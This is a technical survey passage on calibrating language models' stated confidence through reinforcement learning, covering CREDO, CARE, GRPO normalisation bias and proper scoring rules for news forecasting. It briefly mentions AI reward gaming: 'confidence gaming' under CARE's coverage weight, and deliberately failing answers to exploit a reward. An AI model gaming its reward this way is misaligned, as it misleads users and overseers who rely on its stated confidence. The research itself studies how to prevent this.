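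In *ConfTuner*'s experiments, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 HotpotQA questions reduced its ECE on that dataset from 0.48 to 0.04 and raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.74. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell less, from 0.63 to 0.42, and since its accuracy was only 29%, the model must have remained very overconfident.

CREDO, a method by Fan and colleagues, replaces the list of numbers with two special tokens added to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence c is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of both. It can take any value between 0 and 1, and because it is computed directly from the token probabilities, it adds no sampling variance to the loss. CREDO trains c directly with the squared error (c − t)², where t is a mixed target like CalibSFT's. The gradient with respect to the difference between the two logits is 2(c − t)c(1 − c).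 The factor c(1 − c) is 0.25 at c = 0.5 but about 0.01 at c = 0.99, so a model that starts out nearly certain still learns slowly.

In one run on Qwen3-8B, CREDO had an average AUROC of 0.93 on seven mathematics benchmarks and a Brier loss of 0.088, compared with 0.84 and 0.181 for RLCR. CREDO's Brier loss rose to 0.252 when its two tokens were trained only with a reward, and to 0.218 when the training was direct but confidence was computed from the probabilities of ordinary digits. A separate output trained to predict correctness, attached to a model with the 1-or-0 reward, had a Brier loss of 0.111. Much of the information about which answers were right was evidently available without any confidence reward, but RLCR's stated confidence did not reflect it.

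### CARE: confidence relative to other questions

Rodriguez and Rohrbach's method, CARE, changes the reward itself. It pools 384 responses, 32 to each of 12 questions, and sorts them by confidence. For a tolerated error rate r, it finds the threshold τ that accepts the most answers while at most a share r of them are wrong. The coverage reward is then

(2y − 1) × sign(c − τ) × (c − τ)².

A right answer earns a positive reward when the confidence is above the threshold τ and a negative reward when it is below. The signs are reversed for a wrong answer. With τ = 0.5, a right answer earns 0.04 at a confidence of 0.7 and −0.04 at 0.3. CARE averages this reward over seven error rates from 0 to 25%.

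Two more terms pay for varied confidence values:

- Entropy reward: max(−1, 1 − 100m), where m is the share of the pool in the same hundredth of the scale as c. CARE squares the result but keeps its sign.
- Uniqueness reward: 1 − 2s, where s is the share of the pool within 0.01 of c.

Correctness has a weight of 0.5, and the coverage, entropy, uniqueness and Brier terms have 0.1 each. Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that raising the coverage weight carelessly can lead to confidence gaming.

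The rise mentioned earlier, from 0.8% to 42.4% of mathematics answers accepted at a 5% error rate, was for Qwen2.5-7B. With training and testing on HotpotQA, the share rose from 34.7% to 74.7%. This share can jump sharply because a threshold accepts or rejects all answers with the same confidence. But AUROC on mathematics also rose, from 0.68 to 0.84, so CARE did more than break ties. After training on mathematics, the share for a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, rose only from 0 to 0.7% at a 5% error rate, but from 0 to 37.7% at a 10% error rate.

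The ablations below are for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The last column is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over cutoffs that range from accepting only the most confident answers to accepting all of them, so lower is better.

| Reward | Accepted at 5% error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | 42.4% | 12.5% |
| without the Brier term | 40.3% | 12.1% |
| without uniqueness | 30.2% | 13.2% |
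| without entropy | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| without coverage | 16.3% | 19.3% |
| with a pool of 32 responses to one question | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| with a pool of 2,304 responses | 28.7% | 13.3% |
| RLCR | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The pool has to contain responses to more than one question, but a larger pool is not always better. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach enlarged it to 5,000 responses by keeping those from earlier training steps, coverage at 5% error fell to zero, probably because the older responses no longer reflected the current model.

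### Do rewards on single answers push confidence to 0 and 1?

Rodriguez and Rohrbach object that rewards like RLCR's push confidence toward 0 and 1. This is true of each sample, but the average push is 2(p − c), which is zero when the confidence c equals the probability p that the answer is correct. Their histograms are also evidence against the objection, because RLCR almost never produced very low confidences and its values clustered on round numbers at the upper end of the scale.

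The coverage reward, by contrast, does favor the extremes. With the threshold held fixed, its expected value is

(2p − 1) × sign(c − τ) × (c − τ)²,

which rises with c whenever p is above one half and falls whenever p is below. The best confidence is therefore 1 or 0, as under absolute loss, wherever the threshold lies. For an answer with p = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, stating 1 earns 0.20 and stating 0.9 earns 0.128. A Brier term of equal weight takes only 0.01 off the reward for stating 1. One response among 384 has little influence on the threshold, so this calculation should be close to the incentive in training. The entropy and uniqueness rewards are probably what keeps CARE's confidences away from 0 and 1.

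### Does paying for spread create information?

The entropy and uniqueness rewards do not depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose a model cannot tell the ten questions apart, so its best confidence is 0.6 for all of them. It could earn more of these rewards by stating 0.5 or 0.7 at random, but its AUROC would stay at 0.5 on average and its expected Brier loss would rise from 0.24 to 0.25. The increase of 0.01 is the variance of the stated numbers.

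Rewarding spread can therefore bring out information the model already has about correctness, but it can't create new information. If two answers have chances of 0.92 and 0.88 of being correct and the model rounds both to 0.9, no threshold can separate them. Spread also makes rare confidence values more common, so the other rewards can reinforce them. The ablation without the coverage reward fits this account. Its extra values helped at the top of the scale, raising the share of answers accepted at 5% error from 0.8% under RLCR to 16.3%, but they didn't improve the overall ordering, and the average error stayed at 19.3%.

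The combined reward is no longer proper, because the entropy term can outweigh the Brier term. In a pool of 384, a response whose confidence falls in the same 0.01-wide interval as 10% of the pool has an entropy reward of −1, while a response alone in its interval has about 0.55. At a weight of 0.1, moving from the crowded interval to an empty one gains 0.155. The move can lower the Brier term by at most 0.1, however far the new value is from p.

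This incentive weakens as the confidences spread out, because the entropy reward is zero at every confidence value once the pool is spread evenly over the scale. Confidence then behaves like a percentile rank. On the ten questions, a model that ordered them perfectly would spread its confidences from 0.5 to 1 on the easy ones and from 0 to 0.5 on the hard ones. Its Brier loss would be 0.183, lower than the 0.24 from a constant confidence but higher than the 0.15 from stating the true probabilities.

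Rodriguez and Rohrbach acknowledge that CARE's confidences need not match probabilities, so they convert them with an order-preserving curve fitted to 1,000 labelled mathematics problems. When both methods' confidences were converted this way, CARE had a lower Brier loss on mathematics than RLCR (0.148 compared with 0.166), but RLCR had a lower ECE (0.087 compared with 0.125). CalibSFT in principle needs no conversion, because it widens the range of confidences before reinforcement learning and leaves RLCR's proper reward unchanged.

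## Twenty known probabilities: how GRPO's normalisation moves the optimum

A strictly proper reward can also fail because of the training algorithm. When a model forecasts uncertain events, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does, changes which confidence training favors.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, isolated the effect with a synthetic task. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions, assigned each at random to one of 20 categories, and drew each category's rate of "yes" answers uniformly between 0 and 1. The "language model" is a table that holds, for each category, a probability distribution over 99 confidence values from 0.01 to 0.99. It responds to a question by drawing a value from that category's distribution as its confidence in "yes". The reward is the negative of the logarithmic loss.

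A real model might end up badly calibrated because it lacks information, rarely produces the right number, or influences the outcomes it is scored on. The synthetic task largely rules out these explanations. The category contains everything there is to know about a question, the list has a value within 0.01 of every possible rate, and the forecast cannot affect the answer. Each category has about 500 questions, so its observed share of "yes" answers is close to the true rate. Because the best confidence is known for every category, any large error must come from the training algorithm.

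Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with three alternatives:

- GRPO without the division
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), which subtracts a reward predicted by a separately trained model

| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
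| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% |

GRPO pushed confidence to 0.01 in categories with a true rate below 0.5 and to 0.99 in categories with a rate above it. The other algorithms learned confidences close to the true rates. Accuracy does not measure this difference, because it depends only on whether the confidence is above or below 0.5.

The researchers also tested whether clipping, which limits how far one batch of responses can move the model, caused GRPO's miscalibration. With ten updates per batch and either loose or very tight clipping, GRPO's ECE stayed at 0.239 and no other algorithm's rose above 0.008.

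### Varied predictions that barely beat a constant

The paper reports no Brier losses for this task, but they are easy to calculate because the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Xia and colleagues' simulation. A model that states 0.99 when the rate is above one half and 0.01 when it is below favours the correct outcome 75% of the time, so its expected Brier loss is 0.75 × 0.01² + 0.25 × 0.99² = 0.245.

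| Stated confidence | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every question | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.245 | 1.16 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The true rate | 0.167 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.83 |

The second row has almost exactly the ECE and AUROC that Bereket and Leskovec measured for GRPO. Its skill over the best constant is only 2%, compared with 33% for the true rates. This small gain exists only because the list of values stops at 0.01 and 0.99. Stating 0 and 1 would give a loss of 0.25, the same as the constant.

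The extreme confidences do much worse than the constant prediction under the logarithmic loss, which GRPO was supposed to minimize, but they still separate likely from unlikely events. Replacing 0.99 with 0.75 and 0.01 with 0.25 would raise the skill to 25%, so most of the lost skill comes from miscalibration that a simple correction could fix.

### Where the bias comes from

Let r(c, y) be the reward for stating confidence c when the outcome is y. All the responses in a group forecast the same event, so they share one outcome. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same quantities if it does not. The true advantage of stating c, meaning its expected reward minus the model's average, is

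A(c) = p[r(c, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p)[r(c, 0) − μ₀].

The means do not depend on c, so a strictly proper reward makes A(c) highest at c = p.

If GRPO only subtracts the group's average, the expected advantage is (1 − 1/n)A(c), where n is the group size. The factor 1 − 1/n arises because the average includes each response's own reward. It shortens every step by the same proportion and leaves the optimum at p. RLOO excludes a response's own reward from the average, which removes the factor.

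With the division, the expected advantage in a large group is approximately

p[r(c, 1) − μ₁]/σ₁ + (1 − p)[r(c, 0) − μ₀]/σ₀.

The two outcomes now have different divisors. Apart from a constant factor, this is the advantage the model would have if the event's probability were

p̃ = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

So the reward is still proper, but training steers the confidence toward p̃ instead of p. The two are equal only if σ₁ = σ₀.

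Suppose an event has p = 0.7, and in a group of four responses two state 0.7 and two state 0.9. Under the Brier reward, their advantages are:

| Stated confidence | Division | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 0.9 | no | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| 0.7 | yes | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | yes | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 loses four times as much reward when the event fails to happen as it gains when the event happens. Without the division, this larger loss makes 0.7 the better report, even though the event happens more often than not. The division makes the loss and the gain the same size, so the better report depends only on how often the event happens, and that favours 0.9. In this group σ₁ is 0.04 and σ₀ is 0.16, which puts p̃ at 0.90.

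The same would happen with 0.9 and 0.99. Whenever a group contains just two values, the higher one has an expected advantage proportional to 2p − 1, which is positive for every p above one half. Absolute loss creates the same incentive.

For groups with many different values, Tan and colleagues' first condition for a proper reward helps. It fixes the ratio between the slopes of the reward for the two outcomes. If the stated confidences all lie close to some value m, σ₁ and σ₀ are therefore in the ratio (1 − m) to m, whichever smooth strictly proper rule supplies the reward. The odds of p̃ are then the odds of p multiplied by the odds of m:

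p̃/(1 − p̃) = p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − m).

A model that has correctly settled near 0.7 thus has an effective target of about 0.84. Once it moves there, the target rises to about 0.93, and this continues up to the highest value available.

Bereket and Leskovec's simulations show the same pattern. They used p = 0.7 and the logarithmic reward, drew groups of 1,000 confidences from three distributions, and compared GRPO's advantages with the true ones. When all 99 confidence values were equally likely, GRPO's advantages were close to the true ones. When the distribution peaked at 0.7, GRPO overestimated the advantages of higher confidences, and it overestimated them even more when most of the distribution was near the top of the scale. For these three distributions, the formula for p̃ gives 0.70, about 0.82 and about 0.99. A model that starts with widely spread confidences can therefore move toward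 the right value first and overshoot it later.

In an appendix, they found a similar pattern in simulated advantages with the Brier reward, but did not train a model with it. They expected other strictly proper rules to behave the same way but did not prove this. The slope ratio gives an argument that smooth rules do so when the confidences are close together.

### The same bias in language models

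Bereket and Leskovec repeated the comparison with the language model Qwen3-4B, using data from a gene-suppression experiment. Scientists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the activity of other genes in each cell changed. The model had to state, as a percentage from 1 to 99, how likely it was that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity. The test questions were about genes that were not suppressed in the training data.

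| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

The researchers balanced the data so that half of the answers were "yes", which gives the best constant prediction, 50%, a Brier loss of 0.25. A model that stated only 1% and 99% and was right 67% of the time would have a Brier loss of 0.32 and an ECE of 0.32. GRPO's ECE is slightly lower, so not all of its forecasts were that extreme, but its Brier loss was very probably still higher than the constant's.

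The choice of checkpoint makes the comparison somewhat unfavorable to GRPO. The other three models had their best validation reward at epoch 15. The researchers evaluated GRPO at the same point to see where it would end up, although its validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. Stopping early would have limited the decline.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the division in *AlphaBet*, using the Brier reward as well as the logarithmic one. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search for news and forecast events listed on the prediction market Polymarket, with 16 responses per group. Under both rewards, dividing by the standard deviation made the Brier and logarithmic scores worse as training went on, while the accuracy of the most likely outcome hardly changed. In Murphy's decomposition, most of the damage was to reliability rather than resolution, as in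 the synthetic task, and the forecasts had become too extreme.

Ye and colleagues also proved the formula for p̃ in the limit of large groups, for events with any number of possible outcomes. With more than two outcomes, the division sharpens the target, producing overconfidence, if the more likely outcomes have smaller reward spreads. Otherwise it can flatten the target or move probability from one outcome to another. The proof assumes fixed evidence, but in training the model searches separately for each response, so the proof only partly explains the experiment. Several other forecasting projects also leave the division out.

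### Groups that mix right and wrong answers

Forecasts of one event share an outcome, but a model that answers questions may give right and wrong answers within the same group. In a large group of independent answers, the standard deviation hardly depends on which responses were right. Dividing by it then changes the size of the update for that question but not the best confidence. But if the model gives the same answer every time, its responses are all right or all wrong, and the full bias returns. Damani and colleagues' version of GRPO omitted the division, so this bias does not explain RLCR's weak results on some test sets.

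With the ordinary 1-or-0 reward, the division has a milder effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that, in large groups, the division replaces the objective p with 2 arcsin √p. Both are highest at p = 1, so the model should still try to answer correctly, but the weight of each question changes. The slope of the new objective is 2 at p = 0.5 and 3.3 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, so very hard and very easy questions gain influence.

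### Rewarding correctness minus the stated probability

Some models return a probability for each of several options instead of stating a number. As the example with options A and B showed, the 1-or-0 reward pushes such a model toward complete certainty. Subtracting the model's probability for its chosen option from the reward corrects this.

Let qₐ be the model's probability for option a, and let yₐ be 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model draws an option according to these probabilities and receives the reward yₐ − qₐ. A policy-gradient update multiplies the reward by the gradient of log qₐ and treats the reward itself as a fixed number. Since qₐ∇log qₐ = ∇qₐ, the average update is

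sum of qₐ(yₐ − qₐ)∇log qₐ
= sum of (yₐ − qₐ)∇qₐ
= −½∇[sum of (qₐ − yₐ)²].

The expression in brackets is the Brier loss in its original form, summed over all options. On average, the update therefore follows half the negative gradient of this loss. *Narrow Decision Models* gives this proof.

If option A is right 70% of the time and the model picks it with probability x, the average push on x is 1.4 − 2x, which is zero at x = 0.7. The average reward, however, is highest at x = 0.6. The update does not follow the gradient of the average reward because it leaves out how the reward changes with x. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest average reward would therefore select a model with the wrong probabilities.

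In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a decision model this way, with 32 sampled answers per question. They subtracted the group's average reward, which multiplies the average update by 31/32, but did not divide by the standard deviation. They point out that with two options, the divided advantages would depend only on which answer had the larger reward and how often the model drew each one. The distance between the stated probability and the outcome would have no effect, as with the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9.

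A more obvious reward, the Brier score of the chosen option's own probability, fails, as Yuan (2026) shows in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones have 0.4 and 0.1. The reward 1 − (yₐ − qₐ)² is 0.75 for choosing the right option, 0.84 for the first wrong one and 0.99 for the second. The second wrong option earns the most because its low probability was a good forecast, so the update makes the model choose it more often. With two options, both choices always earn the same reward and the model learns nothing.

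In one run with a small Qwen3 model, this reward cut accuracy on sentiment questions from 63.6% to 11.1%. Yuan's run did not divide by the standard deviation, so the failure is separate from GRPO's bias. The failure also does not affect RLCR, where the model states its confidence separately.

### When a direct loss is preferable

If the right option is known for every training question, training can directly minimize the Brier or logarithmic loss of the model's probabilities. This has the same optimum as the reward yₐ − qₐ and avoids the noise from sampling options.

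Most comparisons favor the direct loss or find little difference. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), directly optimizing a proper score reduced calibration error to 3.9 percentage points, from 5.1 with ordinary cross-entropy training (the logarithmic loss on the right option). Policy gradients on sampled answers brought no improvement. Yuan tried four methods that used only the outcomes of sampled options. On four sets of labels that the model had not seen in training, none had a lower average expected calibration error than cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling, which corrects overconfidence with a single number.

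*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) found that a published policy-gradient recipe for biomedical decisions scored 2.5 to 3 points below cross-entropy on chance-adjusted accuracy. The recipe adds random noise to the model's scores for the options, reduces that noise during training, and rewards the noisy predictions with proper scores. As the noise shrinks, so do the differences in reward, but dividing by their standard deviation enlarges them again. This made the noisy part of the update 3.6 to 15 times larger. Removing the division and using a leave-one-out average recovered most of the lost accuracy.

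Gan and colleagues' results are more favorable to reinforcement learning. After 200 steps of supervised warm-up, training with their reward gave an accuracy of 71.7% and an ECE of 0.076, compared with 72.0% and 0.093 for the supervised loss. The reward gave a lower ECE in all three pairs of runs. However, the model trained with the reward was slightly worse at lowering its confidence when a question lacked the necessary evidence.

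A direct loss is possible even when only the chosen option's outcome is visible, although reinforcement learning seems the natural choice there. For example, an office that sends a letter to one department learns whether that department was right, but not which other one would have been. The model can still minimize (yₐ − qₐ)² for the option it chose, with the gradient passing through qₐ. Yuan tested this on 5,000 customer messages to a bank, with ten options each. The direct loss reached 93.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.025, compared with 94.6% and 0.022 for training on all the right answers. Training only on the choices that had turned out right gave 90.5% and 0.078. A policy gradient with the reward yₐ − qₐ, weighted to correct for how the logged choices had been made, was about as accurate as the direct loss.

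When a model reasons in words before it states a confidence, the gradient of a direct loss can pass through the probabilities of the final number, as in *ConfTuner* and CREDO, but not through the choice of words that led to it. Improving the reasoning from outcomes still requires reinforcement learning, and for forecasts of a shared event that means leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

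## News-event forecasting under five proper scoring rules

A model that forecasts news events cannot game its reward by failing on purpose, because its forecast has no effect on whether two governments sign a ceasefire. The probability p is fixed for each question, so a strictly proper rule needs no bonus for correctness. (Open-ended forecasting questions are different, because the model chooses its own answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) combines a reward for accuracy with an adapted Brier score.)

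In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of strictly proper rule for the reward matters. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. One question was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026. The model forecasts events 7 to 90 days ahead. It reads summaries of news articles published before a cutoff date, reasons about them and states the probability that the event will happen. A separate system determines the outcome from later articles.

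The researchers trained five copies of the model for 200 steps each, with eight responses per question, changing only the reward between runs. They used Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation and so preserves each rule's optimum.

### Where each rule puts its weight

The logarithmic and Brier rewards are the negatives of the losses defined earlier. With c as the stated probability and y as the outcome, the other rewards are:

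- Spherical: c/√(c² + (1 − c)²) if y = 1, and (1 − c)/√(c² + (1 − c)²) if y = 0
- Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8): minus the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from c to 1 if y = 1, and minus the integral of t·w(t) from 0 to c if y = 0

As in Schervish's result, w(t) is the weight on users whose threshold for acting on a forecast is t. It is constant for the Brier rule, 1/(t(1 − t)) for the logarithmic rule, and 1/(s√s), with s = t² + (1 − t)², for the spherical rule. It is 72t(1 − t)⁷ for Beta(2,8) and 51,480t⁷(1 − t)⁷ for Beta(8,8).

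If c is close to p, the expected reward falls short of its maximum by about ½w(p)(c − p)². The table, calculated from these weights, compares the cost of a small error at different values of p with the cost of the same error at p = 0.5:

| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.48 |
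| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 6.3 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.0008 |

All the weights are positive between 0 and 1, so each rule has its optimum at c = p, and the best constant prediction under all five is the base rate. With unlimited data and training, a model that could represent p exactly would learn the same forecasts from any of the rules.

In a short run, the rules can still produce different forecasters, because GRPO moves the model further when rewards differ more. Under Beta(8,8), stating 0.2 for an event with a probability of 0.1 lowers the expected reward by only 0.0003, while stating 0.6 for an event with a probability of 0.5 lowers it by 0.014. Beta(8,8) therefore gives the model little incentive to distinguish unlikely events from very unlikely ones, and Beta(2,8) gives it almost none to distinguish likely events from very likely ones.

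Turtel and colleagues restricted all forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the worst logarithmic reward to about −6.9.

### Results compared with the base rate

In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened. Stating 0.285 for every question would give a Brier loss of 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.204 and an average logarithmic score of −0.598. The last column of the table shows skill over this constant prediction, calculated from these figures. The other columns are the paper's results, with five forecasts per question.

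| Reward | Log score | Brier loss | ECE | AUROC | Skill (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 9% |
| Logarithmic | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 19% |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 19% |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 18% |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 18% |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 15% |

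The untrained model already has a lower loss than the best constant, and training with the Brier reward about doubles its advantage. A forecaster would not know the best constant in advance, because it depends on the test outcomes. However, 27.0% of the events in the training set happened, and always stating 0.27 would also give a loss of 0.204. This constant would have an ECE of 0.015, lower than that of any model in the table.

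The gains over the untrained model are probably real. With the Brier reward, the loss fell by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031). With Beta(8,8), it fell by 0.013, and the interval only just excludes zero.

Few forecasting projects publish the score of a constant prediction, but two that do show gains of similar size. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* describes training on prediction-market questions with a reward of 1 − (c − y)². Always stating the training set's base rate earns 0.7709. Training raised the reward from 0.7998 to 0.8294 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.7952 to 0.8475 for GLM-5.3. As a share of the gap between the constant's score and a perfect score of 1, Qwen's improvement over the constant rose from 13% to 26% and GLM's from 11% to 33%. The validation set had only 256 questions, and the scores moved up and down during training.

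Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions with the Brier reward. The evaluation used a rescaled logarithmic score, on which always stating 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always stating 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, scored 22.3. The model scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 afterwards, which are 21% and 30% of the way from that constant prediction's score to a perfect score.

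Mantic also found training more stable with the Brier reward than with the logarithmic one, possibly because the Brier reward is bounded. Turtel and colleagues' training run with the logarithmic reward was not obviously unstable, perhaps because its forecasts were kept within limits.

### Is any of the five rewards better?

The small differences between the trained models are not reliable. The main comparison has one run per reward, so Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds each:

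| Reward | Brier loss, mean | Brier loss, range | ECE, mean | AUROC, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1651 | 0.1638–0.1670 | 0.043 | 0.740 |
| Brier | 0.1662 | 0.1635–0.1682 | 0.066 | 0.740 |

The Brier reward no longer has the lower average Brier loss or leads in AUROC. The three Brier runs differ by more than the four best rewards did in the main comparison. The ranking also depends on how the models are evaluated. With one forecast per question instead of five, the Beta(2,8) model has the lowest Brier loss, at 0.1653.

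In the main comparison, only the logarithmic and Brier models have the best score of the five on the rule they were trained on. The Brier-trained model also has the best spherical and Beta(8,8) scores, and the log-trained model has the best Beta(2,8) score. The model trained on the Beta(8,8) reward has the worst Beta(8,8) score.

This is evidence that the models differ in how well they learned, not only in which errors their rewards emphasize. If all five had made the best possible use of the same information, their expected scores would be equal under any given rule. Beta(8,8) gives little weight to unlikely events, which may have made learning harder on a question set where most events did not happen.

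Computation and learning rate could also have affected the comparison. The Beta(8,8) model's responses averaged 2,692 tokens, compared with 363 for the spherical model, so the runs used different amounts of computation. All runs used the same learning rate, rather than one tuned for each reward.

### Bias, information and noise

A lower Brier loss can come from less bias, more information, or less noise. Bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low, information is the variation in forecasts that relates to the outcomes, and noise is the variation that does not. Turtel and colleagues estimated the three contributions with a method that Satopää and colleagues published in 2021. The table gives each contribution to the improvement as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier loss. A negative number means that the component got worse.

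| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

In every run, lower bias accounts for more than half of the net improvement. The trained models state low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, whose probabilities were apparently too high overall. Correcting this bias requires little understanding of individual questions. A fixed downward adjustment, fitted to the training outcomes, might have removed much of it without reinforcement learning.

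*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also recommends, for the field in general, comparing training under a proper score against a separate calibrator that uses the same data and computation. Otherwise, researchers may credit training with fixing a distortion that a simpler correction could remove.

A fixed adjustment cannot add information. For the Brier-trained model, the gain in information lowered Brier loss by roughly 0.007, compared with 0.011 for the reduction in bias. The rise in skill from 9% to 19% therefore overstates how much better the model became at telling events apart.

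The differences between the Brier and logarithmic rewards in information, noise and bias were consistent across the repeated runs, but the rewards' order on the overall scores was not. Brier training gave about 2.5 percentage points more information, but also 2.3 points more noise and 1.2 points more bias. The extra information and noise have opposite effects on ranking, which may be why the two rewards had the same average AUROC.

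The difference could matter to users because someone who acts on a single forecast benefits from low noise, while someone who combines several can average much of the noise away. When the researchers took the median of five forecasts in the main comparison, the Brier-trained model's loss fell to 0.161, a skill of 21%, and the log-trained model's fell to 0.163. These estimates depend on the assumption that a normal distribution underlies the forecasts, and they come from one base model and one set of questions.

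### The noise in a single outcome

As with right and wrong answers, outcomes of 1 and 0 push a forecast toward the true probability only on average. If a model states 0.4 for an event with a probability of 0.3, the Brier reward pushes the forecast by +1.2 if the event happens and by −0.8 if it does not. The average push is −0.2, which is in the right direction, but the standard deviation of a single push is 0.92, more than four times as large. After 21 independent events of this kind, the average push would be only about one standard error from zero. Sampling more responses to the same question does not help, because they all share the same outcome.

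The noise makes it easier to learn the base rate than to tell events apart. If a model's forecasts are too high overall, the outcomes of all the questions push them down. But the model can learn that one type of event is more likely than another only from questions that involve those types. Xu and colleagues warn that rewards based only on outcomes may, in some training setups, encourage a model to forecast the base rate.

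In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained models on resolved questions from the forecasting platforms Manifold and Metaculus and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models consistently collapsed to stating 50% for every question, which gives a Brier loss of 0.25. That is worse than stating the base rate, unless exactly half of the events happen. Levy attributes the collapse to noise in the outcomes.

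Levy also measured the effect of this noise in a test with known probabilities. The questions were school-level word problems with answers between 25 and 75, and Levy treated each answer as a percentage. Levy rewarded one version of the model for being close to the true answer. For a second version, Levy replaced the answer with either 100 or 0, drawn at random with the answer as the probability of 100. A third version earned a reward only for correct formatting. The first version got about 75% of answers exactly right, the second 65% and the third 67.5%. In this test, training on single outcomes was therefore no better than training with no information about the answers.

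Neither result shows that outcomes are unusable as targets. Levy trained the models with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and wrote in an October 2026 note that this weakens the outcome-based results. In the word-problem test, the division would have pushed answers toward 0 or 100 and away from the true number. It less obviously explains why forecasts settled at 50%.

Training on single outcomes had already worked in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier reward, without the division, on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. The model saw each question only once, because repeated passes led it to memorize outcomes. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts had a Brier loss of 0.190, compared with 0.215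 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1.

The paper does not report what share of the events happened, so the model's skill over the best constant prediction is unknown. If half the events happened, the constant's loss would be 0.25 and the model's skill would be 24%. If only a quarter happened, the constant's loss would be 0.1875, slightly lower than the model's.

### A market price as the target

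On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. A model can learn from this price without waiting for the outcome. Its reward is −(c − q)², where c is the model's forecast and q is the price, and the best forecast is the average price of the events that the model cannot tell apart. The target no longer jumps between 0 and 1, but any systematic error in the price carries over into the best forecast. Xu and colleagues list thin trading, herding and participants' mistakes as possible sources of such error.

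Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that whether the price or the outcome is the better target depends on how many similar events the training data contains. The price is better when there are few, because it is usually closer to the true probability, but outcomes become better when there are many, because their noise averages out.

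If N independent events each have a probability of 0.3, their average outcome estimates that probability with an expected squared error of 0.21/N. Market prices that are always 0.05 too high have a squared error of 0.0025 for any N. The price is therefore the better target for fewer than 84 events, and the average outcome is better for more.

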